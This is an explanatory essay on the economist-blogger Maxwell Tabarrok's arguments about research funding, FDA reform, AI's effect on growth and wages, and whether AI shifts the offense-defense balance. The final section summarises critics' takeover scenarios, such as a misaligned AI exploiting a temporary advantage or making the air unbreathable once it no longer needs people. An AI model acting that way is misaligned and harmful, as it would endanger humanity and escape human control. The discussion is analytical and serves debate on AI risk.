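# Maxwell Tabarrok on AI, economic growth, regulation and safety

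## Who Maxwell Tabarrok is and what he means by progress

Maxwell Tabarrok is an economics PhD student at Harvard who writes Maximum Progress, a Substack newsletter about economics, technology, science and government. His writing is part of progress studies, a movement whose members ask what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. Since late 2023 he has applied that outlook to artificial intelligence, and he is mostly optimistic about the technology and skeptical of governments' ability to manage it. He is not the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok, who also writes about drug regulation.

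Tabarrok has a degree in economics and mathematics from the University of Virginia. He then became a researcher at Dartmouth College. His author page at the Foundation for Economic Education says he worked there on environmental permitting, immigration and metascience, the study of how scientific institutions work and how to improve them. Earlier, he interned at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and at the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own governing rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy, lists three publications on its page for Tabarrok. Two of them describe his most concrete policy idea, a public database of a million peptides that researchers could use to train AI to find new antibiotics.

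### Progress and compound growth

The name "progress studies" comes from *We need a new science of progress*, a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* by the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison. They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries, and complained that no broad movement existed to understand it or speed it up. Historians replied in The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?* that scholars have studied progress for generations, and that innovators ignorant of this scholarship have done great damage to society and the planet. The point about originality is fair, but it matters less for Tabarrok, who asks the narrower and mostly economic question of why growth rates differ and which policies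 change them.

Tabarrok writes that progress is "imperative but not inexorable". In his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that trains writers on progress, he gives two reasons for his interest in it. One is the enormous growth in human prosperity since the Industrial Revolution, which the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls the Great Fact. The other is the "Great Stagnation", the slower growth of recent decades, which he blames on poor policy. If he is right, better policy can raise growth, and the gains compound.

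Everything Tabarrok writes relies heavily on compounding. If a country's income per person starts at $50,000 and grows 2% a year, after 50 years it will be 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as high, or about $135,000. At 4% it will be 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7.1 times as high, or about $355,000. A difference of two percentage points, which looks trivial in any single year, makes the country more than two and a half times richer over a working life. Someone who takes this seriously will consider a policy that slightly slows growth very harmful, even if nobody can identify the victims.

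Economists usually split growth into its sources with an equation such as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labor, and α is the weight on capital, often about a third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as whatever capital and labor don't account for. If output and capital each grow 3% in a year and labor grows 1%, capital accounts for about 1 point of the growth and labor for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for TFP. Economists treat TFP as a rough measure of technology and efficiency, though it also includes anything else they failed to measure.

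### Who pays for research

Tabarrok holds that new technology is the only lasting source of growth. A country that just adds more of the same machines eventually spends all its spare income repairing and replacing the ones it has. This makes research very valuable. In *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* (2023), he asks why private firms spend more on research than the government does, even though much of the benefit goes to others. He also posted the essay as "Why is the government letting private firms outspend them on the world's most important externality?"

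An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Econlib's *Public Goods and Externalities* has the homely case of neighbors who enjoy a tidied yard and pay nothing for it. Research is the same thing on a huge scale. Tabarrok cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that firms recover perhaps 2% of the value their new technologies create; the rest goes to customers and imitators. A government taxes the whole economy and so collects on far more of the benefit. Textbook reasoning says that governments should therefore do the heavy spending. In the figures Tabarrok uses, American firms spend $463 billion a year on research and the public sector $138 billion. (He rounds this to a factor of four; it is closer to 3.4.)

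He also thinks the combined total is far too low. He relies on a thought experiment by Benjamin Jones and Larry Summers in which a country stops all research for one year. It saves that year's research budget but loses a year of growth, about 2%. Every later year starts from a lower base, so the country stays 2% poorer than it would have been. With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 2% of income is worth 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 of a year's income today. If research costs a little under 3% of income, the loss is some 14 times the saving, which is the return Tabarrok reports of $14 of value for each dollar. This is an average return, calculated as if research caused all growth, so the next dollar could earn a good deal less.

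Tabarrok explains why governments pass up these gains by separating externalities across space from externalities across time. Governments are well placed to collect benefits that spread from firm to firm, provided they spread quickly. But no official now in office gains from a discovery whose benefits arrive in 20 years, and the cost comes out of this year's budget. The owner of a firm does gain, even one about to retire, because a buyer will pay for the firm's future prospects, whereas a politician facing a term limit has nothing to sell. In a forum comment, Tabarrok gives the example of a farmer in his last season, who looks after his soil because depleting it would lower the sale price of the farm.

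This explains why an owner might look further ahead than a senator, but it explains the spending figures less well. A firm that kept only 2% of $14 would get back 28 cents on the dollar and would do no research, so either firms keep much more than that or the two estimates measure different things. Tabarrok concedes that his explanation cannot account for the roughly $50 billion that government spends on basic research with no short-term payoff. He still bases his distrust of governments as guardians against long-run risk on this distinction between owners and politicians.

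### Whether discovery must get harder

More money for research helps less if ideas are running out. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that research effort has grown fast for decades while productivity growth has not risen. One popular explanation, the burden of knowledge, is that the more humanity knows, the longer each new scientist must study before adding anything. The evidence seems to support this. Journal authors are getting older, as are Nobel laureates at the time of their best work. Teams are larger, and fewer researchers contribute to more than one field.

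Tabarrok disputed this explanation in *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, posted on January 20, 2024. He argues that knowledge often does not accumulate. By the 15th century, an astronomer needed a lifetime to master the loops within loops of Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, but improving the model after Copernicus placed the sun at the center required almost none of that knowledge. Specialization need not slow people down either, since they can buy the results of knowledge they lack. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning chip design. He thinks decaying institutions explain the aging of scientists and the growth of teams just as well, citing cautious funders, closed networks of grant reviewers, and ever more hurdles for the young.

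Tabarrok's case depends most on the third argument, which has the least evidence behind it. He shows that institutional decay could produce the same trends, but not that it did. Patents also come from larger teams than they used to, even though many inventors work in companies, where academic grant committees have little influence. He admits that an earlier post of his, "Something Is Getting Harder But It's Not Finding Ideas", showed only that something is getting harder and nobody is sure what. The cause matters because if the obstacle lies in institutions, people can fix it, but if it lies in the structure of knowledge, reform would help little and adding many more researchers, human or artificial, would bring diminishing returns.

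### Market failure and a million peptides

Tabarrok is nonetheless wary of calling for government to do more. He explained why in *Don't Endorse the Idea of Market Failure*, posted on March 1, 2024, after the Argentine president Javier Milei used a similar phrase in a speech to American conservatives. In economics, a market failure arises when a decision maker ignores costs or benefits to others. Tabarrok accepts that such failures are common and sometimes massive, but he rejects the inference from "markets are imperfect" to "governments can reliably improve them".

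His example is coal in West Virginia. Economics students learn that a tax should make a coal plant pay for its smoke. The state could tax the industry but subsidizes and protects it instead. He thinks officials pursue their own welfare much as firms do, and that lobbies with a lot at stake beat voters who each lose a few dollars. This is the outlook of public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and bureaucrats as self-interested. One can reply that governments respond to pressure, and that such pressure starts when people name a market failure. Tabarrok leaves room for this, since he wants people to work on officials' incentives before giving them the problem to solve, but he gives no rule for telling when those incentives are good enough.

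His own proposal for public spending suggests where he would draw the line. In IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), he uses "market failure" as a heading and asks for federal money. Resistant infections kill more than 1.2 million people a year. Antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that punch holes in bacterial membranes, are a promising remedy, partly because bacteria struggle to evolve resistance to them. Machine learning could search the vast number of possible chains if there were enough data. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from just over 100,000 known structures, whereas one of the best peptide databases has under 4,000 sequences.

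Nobody has a reason to build and share the missing dataset. Anyone can copy a dataset for free, so a drug company would either not build one or keep it secret. Academics win promotion with striking results and leave their failures unpublished. In IFP's *How Scientific Incentives Stalled the Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), Tabarrok argues that these failures are the data a model most lacks, and that without them it cannot learn to avoid false positives.

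So he wants an institute within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to merge the existing databases for under $5 million and then pay laboratories to make and test a million peptides. One automated line making and testing 8,000 every two weeks would finish in just under five years. At retail prices of about $200 a peptide, synthesis would cost $200 million, and he estimates that synthesis and testing together would cost at most $350 million. He argues from precedents, chiefly the Human Genome Project and the publicly funded protein data that made AlphaFold possible.

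Other researchers have moved in the same direction. DW's *Are scientists finally beating antimicrobial resistance?* covers a catalog of nearly a million potential antibiotic compounds, though it lacks the record of laboratory successes and failures that Tabarrok wants. The institute he addresses has also helped fund 2026 work on improving peptide antibiotics with generative AI, according to NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development*, but that funding went to a model and did not address the data problem.

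### The dispute over the FDA

Tabarrok is much less friendly to government as a gatekeeper. In late 2023 he argued with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. In Astral Codex Ten's *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"*, Alexander sympathized with the libertarian slogan but thought that abolition would break everything that depends on the agency. Doctors use FDA approval as a defense against lawsuits, he wrote, and insurers use it to decide what to cover. He also argued that companies run large, honest trials only because the FDA demands them, and that without it a cheap fake with good salesmen could outsell an expensive drug that works.

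Alexander proposed two smaller changes. Companies could sell synthetic chemicals as supplements, under the light rules that now apply to natural products. And the FDA could create a category of "experimental" drugs, tested for safety but not for whether they work, which doctors could prescribe and insurers could decline to cover.

Tabarrok replied on December 15, 2023 with *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA*. He would limit the FDA's mandatory authority to labeling and make its efficacy testing non-binding. The agency could put a red label on drugs it had not approved and a green one on drugs that had passed its tests, but it could not stop patients from getting either. Prescriptions would remain, and he says doctors already work this way, since perhaps 20% of American prescriptions are "off-label", meaning the FDA never approved the drug for the condition being treated. The government could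 run trials itself to supply the missing data, and either the FDA or another part of the health department could decide what insurers must cover.

Tabarrok responds to concerns about bad doctors by arguing that the FDA makes worse mistakes. The standard example in favor of strict regulators is thalidomide, a nausea drug that caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but that an FDA reviewer kept out of the United States. Tabarrok contrasts this with Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, which the FDA approved on December 11, 2020, three weeks after Pfizer requested authorization on November 20. He estimates that approving it after a single weekend would have saved at least 10,000 lives.

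The comparison vividly illustrates that people blame regulators for approving harmful drugs but seldom for delaying good ones. It is poor evidence for his particular reform, though. Thalidomide was a safety failure, so it is little help in deciding whether efficacy tests should be mandatory, and the vaccine estimate depends on the assumption that earlier approval would have moved up the whole rollout. His off-label argument has a similar gap, because off-label prescribing relies on the system he wants to loosen. A drug prescribed off-label has already passed the FDA's safety review and been shown to work against at least one disease. He also did not answer Alexander's question about factory inspections.

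A commenter accused him of switching between two positions, since an agency with mandatory power only over labels could not ban an unsafe drug either. Tabarrok said he was arguing only about efficacy. The commenter's reading fit his words better. The proposal is clearer in *We Need Major, But Not Radical, FDA Reform*, which Tabarrok posted on February 24, 2024. Under it, the FDA would keep basic safety testing and checks on ingredients, and drugs without efficacy trials would carry a big red warning. He describes this as a return to the FDA of 1960, before Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962. The proposal is fairly close to Alexander's experimental category.

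### The arguments about AI

Maximum Progress has since covered air travel, fertility and, in July 2025, copyright cases about AI. Tabarrok's main arguments about AI are older. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, from December 9, 2023, argues that new technology seldom gives attackers a lasting advantage over defenders. *AI Regulation Is Unsafe*, from April 2024, argues that government control could make AI more dangerous. Also in 2024, Tabarrok disputed the economist Daron Acemoglu's low forecast of what AI will add to growth.

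Tabarrok's fourth argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially any cognitive task a human can do, would not wipe out the value of human labor. He made it in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, published on January 9, 2025. The usual measure of what is at stake is the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital. His follow-up of February 6, 2025, *What About The Horses?*, discusses comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in making a good if they give up less of other things to make it than anyone else does. Suppose a lawyer can draft four contracts or type eight letters in an hour, and an assistant can draft one contract or type six letters. The lawyer is better at both tasks, but gives up half a contract to type each letter, while the assistant gives up only a sixth of one. Both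 therefore gain if the assistant types the letters. Tabarrok's critics asked why comparative advantage had not kept horses in work when machines could replace them.

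## How much AI could raise growth, and what happens to wages

Tabarrok set out his view of AI and growth in "Contra Acemoglu on AI" (2024), which attacks a forecast far lower than most. Acemoglu, who is at MIT, had estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In a country with an income of $50,000 per person, that is about $330 per person a year by the end of the decade. Tabarrok largely accepts the arithmetic but thinks Acemoglu left out the ways AI is most likely to matter.

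### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If a technology works by making particular tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly the share of the economy in those tasks multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, took the inputs from other researchers. Their estimates imply that AI could affect 20% of US labor tasks, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with AI tools found average labor savings of 27%, and since labor is only about half of costs, the overall saving is 14.4%:

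0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Tabarrok rounds the last input to 15%, which would give 0.69%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Acemoglu cuts the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings in work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. He also adds the investment that AI would prompt and gets a rise in GDP of 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade.

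The inputs come from studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Tabarrok finds it strange to assume they will hold for ten years. Few people in 2018 would have listed graphic design or creative writing among the jobs exposed to AI. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling all three makes the answer eight times as large, about 5.3%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, more than ten times his figure.

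Even if firms could profitably use AI for every task in the economy, a saving of 14.4% would add less than 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which is still ordinary growth. Much faster growth would have to come from effects the formula omits.

### Better machines, new tasks and faster science

One omission is what Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation, meaning better machines in tasks that machines already do. He sets it aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Tabarrok says Acemoglu justifies this in a single sentence. The published paper adds some support in a footnote, which reports that occupations exposed to AI tend not to be exposed to robots. But another footnote extends the estimates to all of AI, where this reasoning fails because transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, already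 help to train robots, steer cars and catch credit card fraud. Tabarrok adds that electricity, machine tools and Bessemer steel mostly improved production that was already mechanized, and that they brought the fastest growth in American history.

Acemoglu also leaves out the new tasks that AI might create, though he accepts that they could raise productivity more than cost savings do. The only new tasks he quantifies are harmful ones, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising. He uses a study of Instagram and TikTok in which $53 of revenue per user each month came with $19 of harm. If AI added 2% to GDP through activities like these, the same ratio would mean a welfare loss of 2% × 19/53 ≈ 0.72%. Tabarrok replies that nobody has shown that AI's new tasks will resemble social media, or that the bad ones will outweigh the good. He's right, though he concedes that the headline figure includes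 neither the gains nor the losses.

Tabarrok considers science Acemoglu's most serious omission. Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that large advances from AI-driven science seemed unlikely within ten years. Tabarrok thinks AI-driven science probably has the largest potential effect, since a feedback loop between research and its results could quickly lead to a singularity, the point at which growth runs away. In a milder version, more fields come to rely on computing power for their discoveries and productivity growth doubles. He gives no growth rate or date for the singularity, but he confidently predicts that Acemoglu's small numbers will prove wrong over the decade.

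### Feedback loops and weak links

Ideas make an economy richer, but a richer economy does not automatically have more scientists. If AI can do research, a richer economy can buy more research. Suppose that technology's growth rate is proportional to research effort, which is proportional to the level of technology. Then each doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. Starting from 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 50 years. In practice research has diminishing returns, and growth accelerates without limit only if this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome them.

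Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as the world economy growing 30% a year, which would double output every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Economists including Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have said that such growth could happen if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

The main objection is that some tasks remain bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, the kind of task Jones calls a weak link.

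Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential. With two tasks and an elasticity of one half, output is Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 1, output is 0.5. A machine that does the first task ten times as well raises output to 0.91, and one that does it infinitely well raises output only to 1, because the second task hasn't changed.

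Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used this framework to work out where past American growth came from. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains afterward, as the machine keeps improving. This favors Tabarrok in his dispute with Acemoglu, who counts a one-time saving and leaves out the improvement that follows.

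But Jones and Tonetti also calculate that 87% of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950. When machines improve only in a fixed set of tasks, the weak links soon limit growth. So deepening is powerful mainly when automation keeps spreading to more tasks, and Tabarrok's examples from the second industrial revolution do not separate the effect of deepening from the effect of that spread.

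Their simulations of the future, which include automated research, vary widely with how fast that spread is. If AI follows the pattern of the wider economy, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. They call the numbers preliminary, with good reason, since an earlier draft quoted by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* had output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might come some time after 2100.

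Growth also does not explode in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), even though the model removes the bottlenecks. Once AI does all the essential work in production and science, technology advances at a pace set by the growth of computing power. But Restrepo takes that growth as given, so a richer economy in his model does not build chips any faster. The model therefore leaves out one of the feedback loops that could cause an explosion.

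On balance, this research supports Tabarrok's complaint that Acemoglu omitted the channels that matter most over the long run. It gives much less support to the claim that AI will raise growth "quickly". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws its cautious conclusion from Jones's essay while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast could therefore turn out roughly right for reasons that have little to do with his formula.

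### The steady labor share

Faster growth would not necessarily mean higher pay. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok starts from the fact that workers have received 50–60% of GDP for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. He attributes the apparent fall in that share since the 1990s to statistics that leave out benefits such as employer health insurance.

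He thinks several effects of automation explain this stability. Automation displaces workers, but it also makes goods cheaper, and people spend what they save on other things that need labor. When farming was mechanized, people spent the savings on textiles and cars. Automation also encourages investment in machines that make the remaining workers more productive, and it improves machines in tasks that no longer employ anyone. It creates new tasks too, partly because idle workers are an opportunity for anyone who can invent a use for them. Sometimes even the automated trade grows, as when printing removed most of the labor of making a book and the number of authors rose sharply.

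All of this happened while there were still many tasks that only people could do, but AGI would be able to do the new tasks as well. Tabarrok answers that workers have already faced similar competition. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every job. Low-skilled workers' incomes rose anyway, which he attributes to comparative advantage.

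Comparative advantage guarantees that a person will have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Suppose an hour of AI time costs $1 and yields 10 units of care for the elderly. Care then sells for $0.10 a unit. A person who provides one unit an hour can find work, and trade still benefits both sides, but the wage is $0.10 an hour. If food costs more than that, the person can't live on the wage.

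The outcome changes if AI is scarce. Suppose the same AI could instead write 1,000 lines of code an hour, worth $1 a line, and nobody can build more AIs. An hour of its time is now worth $1,000, a unit of care costs $100, and the person earns $100 an hour. The person's skill is the same in both cases. Tabarrok correctly notes in his essay that AI will not be costless or infinite, but the wage depends on how close to costless it gets.

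### Barnett's case for falling wages

Two weeks after Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett (2025) formalized the problem in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He writes output as Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where A is technology, K is capital, and L is labor, including AI workers that can replace people at any task. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, or a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. With a at two thirds and b at one third, a thousandfold increase in L cuts the wage by 90% if nothing else changes. Restoring it would take a thousandfold increase in capital or a tenfold improvement in technology.

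Barnett accepts that both would grow and thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives, but he is pessimistic about the long run. Technology must eventually approach physical limits, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would then be the scarce inputs. A growing population of AIs would bid up the price of the land that grows food, and wages would fall toward the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

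These are guesses, as Barnett says, and they are about wages rather than how well off people would be. If wages fell, people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) even expect most people to become vastly better off as wages collapse. That depends on most people having some claim on what the machines produce.

### What about the horses?

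Tabarrok reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection, accepting that labor would still have some value but arguing that it might be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. The essayist Gwern was among those who asked about horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Horses still have jobs in entertainment, as Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, but no economic law required that there be as many jobs as horses.

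In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok revises his explanation of why wages should hold up. He originally argued that wages rose despite more competition among workers because of comparative advantage between high- and low-skilled workers. He now says that this "isn't the main part of this story" and attributes the rise mostly to technology and capital growing faster than the supply of labor. This is a substantial retreat, but it improves his argument. Horses couldn't drive tractors, but technology made farmers productive enough to earn a living even as food prices collapsed.

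He also denies that AI will be a perfect substitute for people. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same rate in every task, so an AI worth 10 software engineers would also be worth 10 mechanics or 10 piano teachers. If it is worth 1,000 engineers but only two economists, there are gains from dividing up the work. Even college graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution is a little under 2, while that of perfect substitutes is infinite. By contrast, he claims that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything.

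That claim about engines is doubtful, since horses can steer themselves, find their own fuel and reproduce. More importantly, imperfect substitution doesn't determine what people earn. In the example above, the AI is 10 times better than a person at care, so the person earns $0.10 an hour once an hour of AI time costs $1, even if the AI is 1,000 times better at coding. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, made the same point to Tabarrok in terms of energy. If a human brain needs 100 watts and a better AI needs 10, an employer can always add another AI for less than the person needs to survive. Another commenter observed that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. Tabarrok concedes that more AI could lower the price of what people produce faster than it raises the amount they produce.

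Much therefore depends on technology and on his last argument, about spending. People own the AIs, he says, and will spend much of their new income on whatever is least automated. Google made research far cheaper, yet people spent little of the gain on Google and more on restaurants and healthcare. Horses, by contrast, owned nothing, and the money saved by replacing them went to goods that horses could not make.

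Tabarrok supports his point about technology by quoting Barnett's remark that AGI could speed up innovation enough to more than offset any harm to wages. But in Barnett's essay, the remark describes what follows "if we naively extrapolate" the trend since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett says he does not expect it to last. The two agree about an initial period, perhaps of many years, but disagree about what comes after it.

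Tabarrok calls his argument plausible and "not a mathematical deduction", and he names two scenarios in which it would fail. In one, AI's intelligence stalls while robotics advances rapidly, producing fairly expensive robots that replace many workers without adding much to technology or income. In the other, everyone spends most of their income on something that only AIs can make and that stays expensive, such as status goods in a virtual world where people live most of their lives. He thinks both are unlikely. His critics worry most about a third scenario, in which intelligence and robotics both keep improving and both become cheap.

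### Positive wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo analyzes almost exactly that case, and his results partly support each side. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. People still earn positive wages, because an hour of their work saves computing power that has other uses. Someone whose work AI also does earns the price of the computing power needed to replace them. The care worker's $0.10 follows the same rule, since replacing an hour of their work takes a tenth of an AI hour at $1.

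In Restrepo's model, wages do not fall below subsistence, and on average they are higher than before AGI, as Tabarrok predicts. The result differs from Barnett's largely because Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land to stop growth and assumes that computing power keeps a constant value in terms of output. If food and AI compete for the same land or energy, these wage results may not hold.

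The labor share of income, however, tends to zero, because output grows with computing power while total wages stay below the cost of replicating all human work. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the computing power that civilization might eventually have. Ten billion people would then account for about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Human skill was a bottleneck throughout the past two centuries, so the steady labor share over that period is not evidence against this prediction.

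Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage does not leave any essential tasks to people alone. If AI did only some of these tasks and humans did the rest, output from the human tasks would stop growing while AI's output kept rising, and this would limit growth in the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing every essential task, sometimes alongside people. Similarly, in trade theory with two goods, a large enough country makes both and sets their relative price. Some nonessential work may be done only by people, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but only while they charge less than AI would cost.

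This ceiling also limits how far owners' spending can raise wages. If people become too expensive, owners can buy therapy or better meals from machines instead. The exception is products valued because a human made them, which more computing power can't replicate. Tabarrok mentions handmade luxuries and legal barriers to AI as supports for wages. He says he wants human labor to keep its value without them, but they may be the strongest supports it has if AI is abundant and cheap.

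## Whether AI will favor attackers over defenders

If AI becomes abundant and cheap, people who want to do harm will have it too. How much harm they could do depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking or destroying something compared with the cost of protecting it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, defense has the advantage, and better tools for both sides need not make anyone less safe. But if $10,000 can defeat $1 million of protection, spreading the same tools widely is dangerous.

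The balance between attackers and defenders matters for both misuse, where people use AI as a dangerous tool, and misalignment, where AI acts against human interests on its own. Tabarrok opens *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) with an imaginary argument on X. A pessimist says AI could help one crazy person destroy the world with a bioweapon, an optimist says he can ask his own AI for a vaccine, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun promises that his good AI will take down the rogue one. Tabarrok thinks most such predictions rest on intuition. He looks at history instead and finds little sign that past technological revolutions changed the balance much.

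### Wars, computers and genes

His longest series, the rate of deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013, varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He points out that the rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had airstrikes and tanks. He doubts that technology explains the variation, because technology improved fairly smoothly while deaths rose and fell in cycles.

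Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large share of the online economy. Someone in the 1970s who heard that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced would probably have expected disaster. American military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold, which Tabarrok says is in line with the growth of the economy and its online part. Sequencing a human genome also became a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

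Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that favors attack therefore helps and threatens the same people, so it may not change who has power over whom. He expects AI to transform the world much as the industrial revolution did, without enabling small terrorist groups to destroy countries. He allows that AI might be different, but says this claim "needs a lot of evidence".

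### What the death rate measures

In the comments under Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart listed technologies that did change the balance between attackers and defenders. Castles favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete. Machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War, and tanks then helped attackers. He added that deaths per person depend on too many other things to measure this balance.

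In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) makes the same objection more precisely. The offense-defense balance usually describes two particular states fighting over particular territory, so a worldwide death rate can't measure it directly. A strong defense can raise the death toll by making wars last longer, as it did in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups of the distant past did.

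The flat trend also hides large swings. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, and one reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* put the range at roughly 1 to 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. A return to the average doesn't help if one swing is large enough to kill everybody. O'Keefe originally argued that the worst wars were also getting deadlier. He moved significantly away from that view in May 2024, after another forum member, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that wars vary so much in size that a slight rise in the extremes is weak evidence of a trend. The data on the worst wars therefore conflict less with Tabarrok's argument than his critics first thought.

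The cybersecurity evidence is partly circular. Another LessWrong commenter observed that people put valuable things online only because they can protect them. A few centuries ago a single expert had a decent chance of breaking someone's code, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break. This huge shift toward defense led to a much larger online economy rather than to the end of hacking. So the balance did change, although in a direction that supports Tabarrok's optimism about software.

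Tabarrok's evidence on biology is his weakest. For most of the period he covers, sequencing was far too expensive for a terrorist group, and it makes no difference whether it was 1,000 or 100 times too expensive. One commenter estimated that it had been affordable for only about eight years.

### Attackers with nothing to protect

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, noted that the need to defend does not restrain the person in the example that opens Tabarrok's essay, since someone who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend. David Manheim concluded that if Tabarrok's explanation of past stability is correct, people should worry more about biological weapons, because the explanation does not hold for them.

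Even where the explanation works, better defenses can undermine it. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* describes a fictional country that keeps a stock of contagious pathogens but never uses them, for fear that they would spread back home. A neighbor then builds an impenetrable wall to stop invasions, but the wall would also keep an epidemic on the neighbor's side of the border, which makes the pathogens safer to use.

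Gwern's objection is about weapons that nobody has used. Physicists know how to make nuclear weapons far more destructive than any in the arsenals, including some that would poison large areas with radiation. Governments haven't built them because a sane leader has no use for them, so their absence from six centuries of data isn't evidence that they're impossible. One also can't argue from the billions of people who have lived without destroying the world, because fewer than ten governments were ever in a position to consider such weapons.

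O'Keefe worries mainly about AI takeover, and he thinks a temporary advantage could be enough for one. History has many examples of states that conquered or wiped out their neighbors, and it didn't help the losers that the winners later had to defend themselves. A misaligned AI also might not share the weaknesses it exploits. If it no longer needed people to maintain its machines, it could make the air unbreathable at little risk to itself, while humans would have to spend enormous sums to survive indoors.

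### Oil at $200 a barrel

Tabarrok returned to the subject in 2024 with a better argument in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. He compares fears about new weapons with predictions in the early 2000s that the world would run out of oil and collapse. The forecasters assumed that prices would rise but ignored how buyers would respond. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel and a plastics maker can use $150 of vegetable oil instead, it pays $150, so the oil price is only an upper limit on what a buyer with an alternative has to pay.

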